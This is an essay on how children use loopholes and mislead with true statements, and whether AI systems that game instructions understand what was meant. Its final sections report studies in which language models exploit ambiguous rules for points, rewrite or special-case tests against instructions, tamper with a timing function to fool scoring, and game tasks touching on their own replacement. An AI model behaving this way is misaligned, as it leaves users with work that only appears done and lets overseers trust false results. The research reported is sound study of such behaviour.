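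Even very young children can respond to what someone wants rather than what they literally ask for. In one experiment, an adult who wanted a drink of water asked three-year-olds for a particular cup, not realising it was broken, and the children handed over a different cup that worked.

Asking children about Gemma can help to separate the two explanations.

| Question for the child | Answer from a literal-minded child | Answer from a child who knows what was meant |
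|---|---|---|
| How much trouble will Gemma get into? | None, because she obeyed | More than if she had stopped eating sweets |
| What will Gemma do if she wants more sweets? | Eat gummy bears, since nobody has banned them | Give up sweets, carry on with the M&M's or eat gummy bears, depending on the risk |
| How could Gemma do what her father said but not what he meant? | No answer, because they are the same thing | Eat gummy bears |

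### How much trouble children expect

*Learning Loopholes* gives a total of 733 children, but parents described 425 of them in a survey, and only the other 308 took part themselves. Of those 308, 108 rated how much trouble a character would get into, 140 predicted what a character would do, and 60 invented loopholes. Scientific American instead assigns the 140 children to the inventing task, and BOLD gives the number for that task as 50. Murthy and colleagues, who published what is almost certainly the same inventing experiment two years earlier, report 60 children, which is also the number needed to reach the total of 733.

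Murthy and colleagues asked children aged 4 to 10 to rate how much trouble a character would be in. Each child went through six illustrated stories online. The character complied in two, refused in two and used a loophole in two. For each story, the child picked one of four faces, running from no trouble to a lot of trouble. On this four-point scale, children rated loopholes about 1.8 points above compliance and 0.4 points below refusal.

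Children expected Gemma to be in a good deal more trouble for using the loophole than if she had stopped eating sweets altogether. This difference is the better evidence against literal-mindedness, because a child who thought the loophole counted as obeying her father would expect it to get her into no more trouble than stopping would.

Children expect a loophole to get them into slightly less trouble than refusing. They rated refusal about 2.2 points above compliance for trouble, and a loophole reduced that difference by less than a fifth. That reduction may be enough to make a loophole worth trying, since the child gets to keep eating sweets either way.

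However, children could have been lenient without spotting a trick, because people are also lenient about honest confusion. The children weren't told what the character had understood, and Bridgers and colleagues acknowledge that some in the pilot may have thought the character was really confused. Even so, a child has to know what Gemma's father meant to conclude that she misunderstood him.

Scientific American reports that four-year-olds expected as much trouble for a loophole as for refusal, while children aged five to eight expected less. A literal-minded child would make the opposite mistake and treat the loophole as compliance. The four-year-olds apparently judged by what the parent wanted and gave no credit for sticking to the words. If so, children know what parents want before they learn that following the letter of a request can count in their favour.

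The evidence for a change at five is thin, though. The 108 children were spread over six years of age, so there were about 18 for each year. There may have been fewer, because Murthy and colleagues' description could mean that they excluded 30 of the 108. They also found no sign that the ratings changed with age. They tested for a steady trend, so they could have missed a gap that appeared at about five and disappeared in the oldest children, which is roughly what the news accounts describe. But with so few children of each age, chance could also produce that pattern.

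In the pilot, the gap between loopholes and refusal was wider, at 0.6 points for the ten younger children and almost 1.2 for the ten older ones. Large gaps in very small samples often shrink when researchers test more children, so the 0.4-point gap from the larger experiment is the better estimate.

The pilot is more useful for the children's explanations. When a character refused, children said that he hadn't listened. When a character used a loophole, older children distinguished what the parent said from what the parent meant. One said, "It is doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant." A ten-year-old said the boy in the story had found a way "around his dad's command." A nine-year-old said the boy could "lie about being confused" by his father's request to keep playing his video games. This answer includes almost everything on Gemma's list, including the excuse. However,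 these remarks come from only a few of the oldest children in a group of 20.

Children in the pilot also smiled or laughed at eight of the 20 loopholes, but at only one of the 20 refusals and one of the 20 compliant endings. Loopholes also amused children most in the larger experiment. Ullman suggested to BOLD that loopholes may be funny in the way puns are, because they combine two incompatible things, cooperating and not cooperating. A child who laughed for that reason would have noticed both. But a child might also laugh just because a boy sitting in an empty bathtub with his Legos looks funny. Researchers could test which explanation is right by comparing loopholes with acts that are just as silly but don't depend on a second meaning.

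### What children expect others to do

The 140 children who made predictions were aged five to nine. They heard similar stories and learned whether the character agreed with what the parent wanted. Dinerstein reports that children predicted compliance 90 per cent of the time when the character agreed and 46 per cent of the time when the character disagreed. The remaining predictions in the cases of disagreement were split evenly between loopholes and refusal, so children predicted loopholes about 27 per cent of the time, compared with at most 10 per cent when the character agreed.

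This doesn't prove that children think of loopholes as deliberate, because a literal-minded Gemma would also eat gummy bears only if she wanted sweets. The predictions of compliance are more revealing. In nearly half of their predictions, children expected the character to give in and do what the parent really wanted. A child who took "No more M&M's" literally would have no reason to expect Gemma to go without sweets when she wanted them and nobody had banned gummy bears.

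Changing the consequences of refusal would distinguish loophole use from misunderstanding better than changing the goals. A child who uses a loophole to stay out of trouble has little need for it when refusing carries no penalty, whereas a child who has misunderstood will do the same thing whether or not refusal is punished. Bridgers and colleagues found that people expect loopholes most when goals conflict and refusing has negative consequences.

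### Inventing loopholes on request

The last group, 60 children aged five to nine, had the hardest task. An experimenter on Zoom told them that the child in each story wanted to be a little tricky and sneaky but didn't know how. The experimenter explained the trick with three examples, and the children then had to come up with their own tricks for six new requests.

The children gave 357 answers, of which 159, or about 45 per cent, were loopholes. Older children produced more loopholes. Five-year-olds suggested refusing more often than they suggested a loophole, while eight- and nine-year-olds suggested loopholes more often than anything else.

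These answers are hard to explain if the older children were literal-minded. In one story, a father tells Shaan to do some writing before he goes out to play. A child who thought the father wanted only one word would see nothing sneaky about writing one word, and would look for a different trick. To succeed repeatedly, a child has to know what the parent wants and find a way to avoid doing it.

The examples may have made suggesting loopholes easier, because several of the stories allow the same kind of loophole. Gemma replaces one sweet with another, and a boy who is told "No more computer tonight" moves his cartoons to a tablet. Other characters do only a token amount of what was asked, such as leaving three pieces of popcorn when told not to eat all of it. A child who had just seen one swap could suggest another without thinking much about what the parent meant. The researchers varied which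 stories served as examples, so they could check whether children did better on requests similar to the examples they had seen.

But a poor score doesn't show that a child failed to understand the request. Suppose a parent tells a child to eat their peas before having more pizza, and the child suggests throwing the peas away while nobody is looking. That is sneaky, but it doesn't count as a loophole because it fits no reading of the words. The child still knows what the parent wants. Some of the five-year-olds may have understood the requests but not how to play the game.

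Five-year-olds did badly at this, although parents say that children start using loopholes at about that age. This may be partly because loopholes are easier to find at home, where children know the rules well, have a real reason to get round them and need only one good idea every few weeks. The experiment called for six in one sitting. Also, some of the earliest loopholes that parents reported were probably misunderstandings. Murthy and colleagues suggest that judging loopholes and inventing them may draw on different abilities, so children could recognise a loophole well before they could reliably think of one.

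### Other abilities that develop at the same age

Bridgers and colleagues expected children to start using loopholes between the ages of five and seven, based partly on when children come to understand scalar implicatures, such as inferring "not all" from "some." To make that inference, a listener must think of what the speaker could have said instead, which young children may find hard. Finding a loophole also requires keeping more than one possible meaning in mind.

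In irony, as in loopholes, the literal meaning differs from the intended one. If someone arrives extremely late and a colleague says "You are really punctual," the listener has to see that this is a criticism. *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony* explains that children must use the context to infer the speaker's attitude and intention.

The most demanding of these abilities is second-order belief, or knowing what one person believes about another person's beliefs. Plausible deniability seems to require it, because Gemma would be counting on her father to believe she thought he meant only M&M's.

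But Gemma might use the loophole without thinking about her father's beliefs. Suppose she once switched to gummy bears by mistake, and her father laughed and let her keep them. She could do it again just because it had worked. She would then be more like the boat that circled for points than the Cossacks, who knew what their officers meant.

The age at which loopholes appear can't settle this, because so much else changes between five and seven. Children also start losing their milk teeth at about six, for example, and nobody thinks the two are connected. Many mental abilities mature at different ages, so some are bound to appear at the same time as loopholes. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Children’s ability to detect ambiguity in disagreements sharpens*, reports that children get much better between seven and eleven at treating a disagreement as a sign that a message was ambiguous. Blakey,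 of the University of Sheffield, describes research finding that children can bargain by reasoning about the other side's intentions from about seven.

Measuring these abilities and loophole use in the same children would provide better evidence. If six-year-olds who understand second-order beliefs are better at loopholes than six-year-olds who don't, age can't be the explanation, although general intelligence or language fluency still could be. Bridgers and colleagues said in 2021 that they were looking for such links.

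### Autistic and non-autistic children

Another test is to compare autistic and non-autistic children, because many psychologists think autistic people have difficulty with theory of mind. If they do, and if using loopholes requires an advanced form of it, autistic children should use fewer loopholes or start later.

In *Exploring Loophole Behavior*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2024) surveyed the parents of 200 autistic and 200 non-autistic children. The groups did not differ in their tendency to use loopholes or in how that tendency developed with age. Parece and colleagues conclude that autistic children are capable of the complex social reasoning involved in using loopholes. They add that autism varies widely between people, and that researchers have struggled to find any single task that separates autistic children without intellectual disabilities from other children.

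*Comparing Developmental Trajectories of Loophole Behavior in Autistic and Neurotypical Children* (Broski, 2024), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis from the same laboratory, found slightly different results. It compared 202 autistic children with 431 neurotypical (non-autistic) children. Loopholes were common in both groups, but the autistic children started using them significantly later. The ages at which loophole use peaked and stopped did not differ significantly.

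The two results are probably not independent. Laura Schulz worked on the paper and supervised the thesis, and the autistic groups are so close in size that they may be largely the same children. If so, the results could differ because the thesis had a larger comparison group, which makes a small delay easier to detect. The paper, which found no difference, could also have missed a modest one. If about 60 per cent of children use loopholes, as in the American survey, a study with 200 children in each group would miss a true difference of ten percentage points nearly half the time.

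Parents' reports are an especially awkward measure here because autistic children have a reputation for taking words literally, and a parent could easily mistake a literal misunderstanding for a loophole. A notice at League School invited parents to take a survey from Schulz's laboratory about children diagnosed with autism. Its example of a loophole was a child who puts a phone on the table and keeps watching it, with no mention of whether the child knew what was meant. The survey itself may have been more careful, but if parents counted literal misunderstandings as loopholes, the autistic group's figure would be too high, which could hide a real difference.

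The test also assumes that autism involves a deficit in theory of mind, which LaCroix (2023) disputes in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*. LaCroix argues that research has failed to support this idea and calls it pseudoscientific. If LaCroix is right, there was no reason to expect autistic children to use fewer loopholes, and the similarity between the groups doesn't show whether using loopholes requires theory of mind.

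If the parents were right, it is hard to maintain both that using loopholes requires advanced theory of mind and that autistic children generally lack it. The comparison can't show which belief to give up. The later start that Broski reports is consistent with theory of mind helping, but a language delay could also explain it.

### How to catch a child in the act

A child who can explain Gemma's trick to a researcher might not be thinking about what a parent meant when using a loophole themselves. The same is true of language models that can state what a user wanted and then do something else. Critics who don't accept a model's correct answer as proof that it acted on that understanding should be equally careful with children. The Canadian children's descriptions of their own minimal compliance come closer to proof, but these children were at least nine and were explaining their behavior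 afterwards.

An experiment could test younger children directly. A researcher would give each child a tablet with a favourite cartoon on it and, after a few minutes, say "Please put the tablet down." Earlier, some of the children would have overheard her say that she needed to save the battery for a call, and the rest would have overheard her worrying that someone might drop the tablet. Some children might lay the tablet on the table and keep watching. This would be consistent with her purpose for those who had heard her worry about dropping it, but those who had heard about the battery would be using a loophole, provided they had understood her.

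To check that children understood a request, the researcher could make the same request of a puppet and ask the child to help the puppet do what the researcher wanted. A child who switches off the puppet's tablet but leaves their own running probably understood the request. Half of the children should help the puppet before hearing the request themselves and half afterwards, because helping first might discourage them from trying a loophole.

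The researcher should also tell some of the children that it is fine to say no. If children use loopholes to stay out of trouble, the ones who are told this should mostly say no and carry on watching. If they have misunderstood the request, permission to refuse should make little difference, and they should still lay the tablet on the table.

Video of the children could provide one more clue. Mazor et al. (2026), in *Pretending not to know*, point out that people who feign ignorance have to imitate how they would act if they really didn't know. The children who had heard only about the risk of a drop would show how children watch when they aren't pretending. Observers who didn't know what each child had overheard could record behaviours such as a pause before putting the tablet down, a glance at the researcher or a badly hidden grin, to see whether the battery group differed.

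## How children learn to deceive with true statements

A child who uses a loophole twists someone else's words. Children can also palter, which means misleading people with true statements of their own. Both seem to require much the same understanding of other people. If that understanding is what makes loopholes possible, children should start paltering at about the same age as they start using loopholes. But few researchers have looked for paltering in children, and most of the good evidence about it comes from adults.

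### "I brushed my teeth"

Suppose a father asks his daughter at bedtime whether she has brushed her teeth. She hasn't, and she doesn't want to get out of bed, so she says "I brushed my teeth," which is true because she brushed them yesterday. Her father assumes, as people in conversation generally do, that her answer is relevant to his question, so he concludes that she brushed them tonight.

The daughter's words are true, but they defeat the purpose of answering, which is to inform her father, just as a loophole defeats the purpose of a request. If he finds a dry toothbrush, she can say she meant yesterday, much as Ullman's son could say he had put the tablet down. A three-year-old might say the same thing by honest mistake, after mixing up the days.

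*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from two other kinds of deception. The daughter would be lying by commission if she said "I brushed my teeth tonight," and by omission if her father remarked that she must have brushed them already and she said nothing. The paper's opening example also depends on tense. In January 1998 Bill Clinton told an interviewer that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky, which was true because the relationship had ended months earlier.

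The daughter has arguably just lied, because "I brushed my teeth" means tonight when it answers a question about tonight. A clearer palter would be to run the toothbrush under the tap and call out "My toothbrush is wet!" Either way, she has to know what her father wants to find out and that he will take her words as an answer. She also has to think of a true sentence that will mislead him, which an ordinary liar doesn't need to do.

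### From false denials to lies that fit together

Psychologists often study lying by asking a child not to peek at a hidden toy, leaving the child alone with it, and later asking whether the child peeked. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee, who have run many such experiments, divide the development of lying into three levels. *It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, 2025) summarises these levels.

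Some children of about two deny having peeked, but they may not be trying to deceive. A "no" might mean "I wish I hadn't." The University of Portsmouth's *Understanding dishonesty in children* describes a study that followed 252 toddlers from 18 months to two and a half years old. Of those who peeked, 27 per cent denied it. But 40 per cent of children said they had peeked when they had not, which gained them nothing, so a wrong answer from a toddler is poor evidence of a lie. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* suggests that lies at this age may be impulsive, because children have little control over what they do.

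Between the ages of three and four, children deny what they did and try to look innocent, but they often give themselves away. When the experimenter asks them to guess what the toy is, many children under five name it correctly, which psychologists call semantic leakage. The evidence for deliberate deception is much stronger at five than at three. *Individual and Contextual Factors Involved in School-Age Children's Self-Serving Dishonest Behavior* (Prodan, 2023) describes an experiment in which 87 per cent of five-year-olds lied about where a prize was so that they could keep it, compared with 29 per cent of three-year-olds.

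Between the ages of six and eight, children get better at keeping their lies consistent. A child who has denied peeking now guesses wrongly or says they have no idea.

Talwar and Lee connect these changes with theory of mind. They link denying a misdeed to first-order belief, because a child who hopes to be believed has to understand that an adult can believe something false. They link keeping the lie going to second-order belief, because the child has to consider what the experimenter thinks the child knows, and then guess as a child who hadn't seen the toy would.

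Children also use theory of mind to catch other people's lies. Yeter and colleagues told 128 Dutch-speaking children, aged 4 to 14, about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed. She asks her two sons who put "something" there. One says he didn't put anything in her bed, and the other says he didn't put an apple there. Seventy-three per cent of the children picked the second boy and explained that he had given himself away. Children who understood first-order false beliefs did better, even after the researchers controlled for age.

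### What young children call a lie

Adults can tell themselves that paltering isn't lying. Whether children can do the same depends on what they think a lie is.

In the 1980s Heinz Wimmer, Silvia Gruber and Josef Perner found that children aged four to six call a well-meant false statement a lie, even when the speaker is simply mistaken. *Theory of Mind and Preschoolers' Understanding of Misdeed and Politeness Lies* (Vendetti, Kamawar and Andrews, 2019) cites several studies in which children did this until about age eight. But in some of those studies, the same children judged liars differently from people who were honestly mistaken. They seem to understand the moral difference before they use the word "lie" as adults do.

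Vendetti and colleagues tested 99 children with simpler stories, in which characters either lied or told the truth about a misdeed or about something they disliked. Four-year-olds identified lies more often than chance, but they judged liars no more harshly than people who told the truth. Five-year-olds identified lies more accurately, judged liars more harshly and punished them more. Identifying lies was associated with understanding first-order beliefs, and judging and punishing liars was associated with understanding second-order beliefs.

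Antomo, Müller and colleagues (2018) found in *When children aren't more logical than adults* that people class false implicatures as lies, with similar results for children aged five to six, children aged eight to nine, and adults. If young children thought a lie was just a false sentence, they should instead judge that the daughter had not lied. *Truthful but Misleading* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a statement with a false implicature, in which a speaker says "she is smiling at you" while knowing that the woman is angry.

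Young children may call something a lie when it leaves the listener believing something false, as both an honest mistake and a misleading truth do. This would reconcile two results that look contradictory, since young children seem to ignore the speaker's intentions when they judge honest mistakes and the literal truth when they judge misleading statements. It would also fit the four-year-olds who expected as much trouble for a loophole as for refusal, since they too seemed to give no credit for literal compliance. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the participants in Antomo and colleagues' experiments did distinguish false implicatures from false statements, even though they called both lies.

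Other studies have suggested that children miss implicatures at this age. Antomo and colleagues attribute this to "pragmatic tolerance," in which children may notice that a statement is misleading or incomplete but let it pass. Their own stories were written for children and made the implied meaning matter, which may be why even the youngest did well. Children did equally well whether the implicature came with a particular word, as "not all" comes with "some," or depended on the situation, as with the lunch guest who mentions a one o'clock class.

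### Children who mislead with the truth

Recognising a misleading truth is easier than thinking of one, and there is little evidence that children produce them. Hu and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They played ten supposed animal sounds to 79 Chinese children aged 6 to 18, who had to write down the name of each animal. A laptop behind each child displayed pictures of the answers. The experimenter told the child not to look round and then left to take a phone call. Five of the sounds came from a machine, so a child who wrote down the displayed answers for those had probably peeked. A hidden camera showed that 51 children peeked.

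The experimenter then asked the children how they had guessed correctly. Of those who had peeked, 37 credited their knowledge or reasoning, 13 said they had just guessed, and eight gave an irrelevant answer, such as that the sound was not clear. Some children gave more than one kind of answer. Claiming a lucky guess is hard to disprove, but it is still false. Hu and colleagues count only the irrelevant answers as possibly truthful.

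Those answers became more common with age. Each extra year of age raised the odds of such an answer by about 30 per cent, but only eight children gave one, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 63 per cent. Two of the eight had already admitted to peeking, so they had less to hide. A flustered child might also say that the sound was not clear without intending to mislead anyone. The study may also have missed some palters, since a child who explained a correct answer by mentioning a wildlife programme may really have watched it.

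By the age of four, children can deceive by telling the truth. In *Children's second-order lying* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2018), children hid a coin in one hand and told an opponent which hand it was in. The opponent knew that the child was trying to trick them and did not always look where the child said. To win, the child had to switch between lying and telling the truth. Success was associated only with an early form of second-order reasoning, the understanding that one person may not know what another knows.

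*The Art of Telling the Truth to Deceive* (Prodan and Visu-Petra, 2022) distinguishes two ways to deceive with a true statement. A double bluffer expects the listener to disbelieve the statement, while a palterer expects the listener to believe it and draw the wrong conclusion. In the paper's example of paltering, a mother asks her child whether he has finished his homework, and he says that he wrote an essay, though he hasn't done the rest. Prodan and Visu-Petra knew of only three studies of children who tell the truth to deceive, and all three were about double bluffs.

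One of the three became Prodan's experiment with 101 children aged 8 to 10. About 71 per cent of them did well enough at the coin game to count as double bluffers. In some rounds the opponent always chose the hand that the child had not named. A child could therefore learn from the points alone to name the correct hand, as the boat learned to circle the lagoon, without thinking about anyone's beliefs. But children who were better at working out what people don't know were more likely to succeed, which suggests that many did think about the opponent.

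Even then, the children only had to say "left" or "right." Prodan and Visu-Petra consider this rudimentary compared with how people use the truth to deceive in ordinary life. The boy with the essay had to choose one fact from his whole afternoon that would mislead his mother.

### How adults use and judge paltering

Adults often palter, at least when negotiating. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives taking a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Fifty-two per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 per cent said they told outright lies that often. When they paltered, 32 per cent thought they were being honest, compared with 5 per cent when they lied.

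Some caution is warranted with these survey figures. One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of falsifying data in other papers and denies it. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records what Gino's four co-authors say about who collected the data. Three say that Gino helped with the survey of executives but with none of the other studies, and the fourth doesn't know. Todd Rogers has posted the survey data online.

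In one study, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. When a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems, participants could all choose to tell the truth. Some could instead lie and say that it never had, while others could palter, by truthfully saying that the car drove smoothly and had started in the freezing cold the week before. The researchers gave the lie an 80 per cent chance of making the sale, the palter 60 per cent and the truth 30 per cent. Of those who could palter, 71 per cent did, compared with 55 per cent of those who could lie, although paltering was less likely than lying to make the sale and earn them a bonus. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie.

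People are much less forgiving of paltering when they are its targets. In another experiment, 80 students each tried to sell land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When the seller asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer admitted them, lied, or paltered by saying that the company had only ever developed residential property.

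| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty after sellers learned the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter misled sellers almost as well as the lie. It also did almost as much damage to the buyer's reputation, and the small difference in honesty ratings could be due to chance. Going by the ratings alone, paltering instead of lying reduced the damage to perceived honesty by less than a fifth. When children rated how much trouble a character would be in, they gave loopholes a similar reduction, although honesty and trouble are different.

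Rogers and colleagues also had people judge paltering from both sides. In a used-car story with 258 participants, those who played the seller rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, below the middle of the scale, while those who played the deceived buyer gave the seller 2.5. In a live online negotiation with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, but their sellers rated it at 2.8. Sellers in the honest group also rated buyers 1.5 points lower than the buyers rated themselves, so paltering accounts for only part of the 2.2-point gap.

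The researchers told the honest group to answer the question directly and without lying, but 10 of the 51 buyers in that group paltered anyway. These buyers didn't lie, but they hardly answered directly, which comes close to using a loophole in the researchers' instructions.

In the online negotiation, paltering made deals less likely even before anyone found out about it. When the researchers had told the buyer to palter, 15 per cent of pairs failed to reach a deal, compared with 2 per cent in the honest group. Buyers in the paltering group who reached a deal made about 16 per cent more profit, but counting the failed negotiations erased this advantage.

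Paltering also seems less ethical when it answers a direct question. In a final study of 255 people, sellers who imagined paltering in reply to a direct question rated themselves as less ethical than sellers who imagined volunteering the same misleading facts. By that standard, the daughter's remark about her wet toothbrush would have been less unethical if she had made it before her father asked.

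### How well the ages match

Scientific American quotes Laura Wagner, a developmental psychologist at Ohio State University, who thinks that finding loopholes and lying take similar mental skills. The ages at which children develop these behaviors fit that idea reasonably well for lying, but provide little evidence about paltering.

| Ability | Age at which it appears |
|---|---|
| Telling the truth as a double bluff | By 4 |
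| Using loopholes | About 5 or 6 |
| Classing a misleading truth as a lie | By 5 or 6, the youngest group tested |
| Telling lies that fit together | 6 to 8 |
| Inventing loopholes reliably on request | About 8 |
| Paltering | Unknown; at most a few clear cases among children aged 6 to 18 |

No published study seems to have measured loopholes together with either paltering or lying in the same children, so the match in ages is only weak evidence of a shared skill.

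Children could well learn to palter later than they learn to use loopholes, even if both depend on the same understanding of other people. A child using a loophole only has to find a second meaning in the parent's words, whereas a child who palters has to come up with the words too.

Children may also have less reason to palter than to use loopholes. A parent will notice if a child refuses to stop watching videos, but may never check whether a child who says she has brushed her teeth is telling the truth. Adults in the car experiment gave up a better chance of a bonus to avoid telling an outright lie, and their ratings suggest they did this because paltering felt more ethical. Nobody has shown that six-year-olds feel the same way. Hu and colleagues suggest that children turn to less direct forms of deception after learning that false statements are risky. In their study, older children who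 had peeked were somewhat less likely than younger ones to deny it, and more likely to give an irrelevant answer.

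## Whether AI systems that game instructions know what was meant

When an AI system games an instruction, researchers can ask the same question they ask about children, which is whether it failed to understand what the person wanted or understood and did something else. They can often study this with better controls in AI systems. A parent who suspects a loophole usually sees the behavior only once, while someone testing a language model can make the same request hundreds of times, change a single word, and read the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts.

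The simplest check is to ask the system what the person wanted, but a right answer doesn't show that the knowledge affected what it did. Behavior that changes with the system's goals is stronger evidence. A system that sincerely takes "some gold rings" to mean one ring should hand over one ring whether or not it has a reason to hoard them. The system's written reasoning can also help, if it shows the system considering two readings and picking the one that suits its goal.

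Even then, a system that is told to give away "some" rings and tries to keep as many as possible only has to find the smallest number that "some" allows, whatever the user meant.

### Judging loopholes and inventing them

Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023) gave language models two tasks that psychologists had developed for people. In one, the models rated how much trouble a loophole would cause, how upset the other person would be and how funny it was. In the other, they had to come up with new loopholes for a given situation. Many of the models, like adults, rated loopholes as causing less trouble and upset than outright refusals. The models were worse at recognizing the humor. Only two, OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, could produce new loopholes, and GPT-3.5 came closest to people.

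If Ullman is right that loopholes are funny because they combine cooperation with noncooperation, a model that failed to recognize the humor may have detected only one of the two, or it may have been bad at judging humor of any kind. These models are now several generations old, and they rated the loopholes as bystanders. A model can accurately rate how much trouble a loophole causes without using that information when it receives the request itself.

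### Models with something to keep

Choi and colleagues gave models requests that left room for a loophole. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all since overtaken. In the gold-ring test, they told the model both to keep its objects and to comply with a user, who asked for "some". They counted handing over none as non-compliance, one as a loophole, and two or more as compliance. They varied the stock from 10 objects to 10,000, and the objects from paper clips to sports cars.

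The larger of the two Llama models used the loophole, giving away exactly one object, in 318 of 480 trials, or about two-thirds. Gemini 2.0 Flash also used it. The Qwen models tended to give more than one object, though the bigger ones gave fewer than the smaller ones.

In a separate multiple-choice question, 11 of the 14 models, including both that used the loophole, always answered that the user wanted more than one object. But the question was easy enough that a Qwen model less than a twentieth the size of the larger Llama was among the 11. The question also listed the right answer among the options, and the model's choice had no consequences.

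A second experiment comes closer to showing a choice. The model played a card game with an ambiguous rule, for example that a player earns 10 points if the card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. A heart-shaped card with a black background and an H earns 10 points if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if the card must also be diamond-shaped.

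Choi and colleagues gave the models each rule in two versions, with the payoffs swapped. A model that always reads the rule the same way gets the better payoff in one version and the worse payoff in the other, so it averages 50 on a scale from 0 (always the worse payoff) to 100 (always the better one). A model that switches to whichever reading gives the better payoff scores higher. A model that ignored the rule would also score higher, but the larger models mostly followed it. On cards that allowed only the lower payoff, they accepted that payoff more than 90 per cent of the time.

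Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched readings the most, though it still fell far short of 100. In one published example, it worked through the card just described and concluded that it had earned 10 points. It then noted that it was supposed to get as many points as possible, looked for "any valid interpretation that would give me 90 points instead," and used the second reading to claim 90. Claude had not misread the rule, since it arrived at 10 first.

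However, the card game includes no person whose intended meaning the model could get around. To test how well the models understood intent, the researchers asked them whether the opponent would prefer the model to score more points or fewer. The larger models nearly always said fewer, but an opponent would want that regardless of what the rule's author intended.

A tax version of the experiment, in which the model acted as a tax agent applying an ambiguous law, has a different problem. When the researchers asked whether the government would prefer the client to pay more or less, the larger Llama answered "more" only 7 per cent of the time, and the largest Qwen 4 per cent. Several models reasoned that high rates encourage tax avoidance or slow the economy, and some cited the Laffer curve, which holds that beyond a certain point higher rates bring in less revenue. A tax agent who believes this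 sees no conflict between a low tax bill and what the government wants, so a low bill is poor evidence that the model exploited a loophole.

The stakes made little difference. The models that used the ring loophole gave away only one object even when they had 10,000, and were as stingy with cheap objects as with expensive ones. Choi and colleagues also gave the models 36 stories that Bridgers and colleagues had written for people. The models that had kept their rings tended to choose loopholes here too, but their choices did not consistently depend on whether the request came from a boss, an equal or a subordinate. A person who expects a loophole to annoy someone has a reason not to use one just to keep a paper clip. The models showed no sign of weighing the annoyance against the value of the object, which suggests that they were following an order to keep things.

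The experimenters had given the models that order, so the ring and card results can't show whether a model would shortchange its users without it.

### Gaming without an assigned conflict

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, repeatedly found that models cheated on its tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the systems were aware that users did not want this and did it anyway. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a case from METR's work in which a model tampered with the function that tells the time, which tricked the scoring program. Nobody tells the model to work against the user in ordinary software tasks, so any goal that conflicted with the user's must have come from the model's training or from how it understood the task.

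Cheating is often hard to tell from success, since both produce a passing score. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by building tasks that a model could pass only by violating the written specification. They took programming tasks that each had a specification and a set of automatic tests, then altered the tests to conflict with the specification. In the simpler version, one test requires a wrong answer, as if a calculator had to return 5 for two plus two. In the contradictory version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

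On tasks built from real problems in open-source software, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the simpler version and 54 per cent of the contradictory one. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the contradictory tasks and OpenAI's o3 49 per cent. On self-contained programming puzzles, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the simpler version.

The 54 per cent cheating rate on contradictory tests is better evidence of a choice than the 76 per cent rate on single odd tests. A model that meets one odd test might in good faith take it as a correction to the specification, as a new employee might assume that a form is right and the handbook is out of date. But two tests that contradict each other can't both be corrections. The models also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, which would be surprising if confusion had caused the cheating.

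The way models game tests is also evidence of what they knew. One contradictory test required a single value to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 passed it by creating an object that counted as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that recognised a particular test and gave a different answer the second time it ran. Such code works only because the model built it around the test. Writing it depends on knowing that an honest solution would fail, so the model had that knowledge at the time and didn't come up with it later under questioning.

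Most of this behavior would not count as a loophole if a child did it. The Claude models cheated mainly by rewriting the tests, although they had been instructed in capital letters not to. No reading of that instruction allows this, so it is closer to non-compliance. GPT-5 followed that instruction literally, because its object left the tests unchanged, but it still violated the specification.

In some cases, an AI system may have honestly misunderstood its instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace some outdated option names in a database program, but the altered test expected an outdated name to take priority over the new one. Claude wrote the code that way and justified it as "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Parents face the same difficulty when a child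 says he thought they meant only the Xbox.

Vague instructions can also make a model look more disobedient than it is. On the contradictory puzzles, GPT-5 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under the two loosest sets of instructions but only 1 per cent under the strictest. The loosest told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests. It could not do both, so a model that rigged its code to pass was following one of its two instructions. Clearer wording mattered much less on the contradictory software tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66 per cent of the time under looser instructions and 54 per cent under strict ones.

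In some of their eight tasks, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared a case where the model has something to lose with one where it doesn't. In one task, the model decides which of a user's emails the user should see. A colleague writes to recommend a better assistant, either for email, which would replace the model, or for the chat program Slack, which would not. In another, a customer-service model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers check whether it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. A model that had misunderstood its job would make about as many mistakes in both cases. However, the highest average rates of gaming came from tasks without such a comparison, including one in which a model could reach its sales quota by logging an invalid sale.

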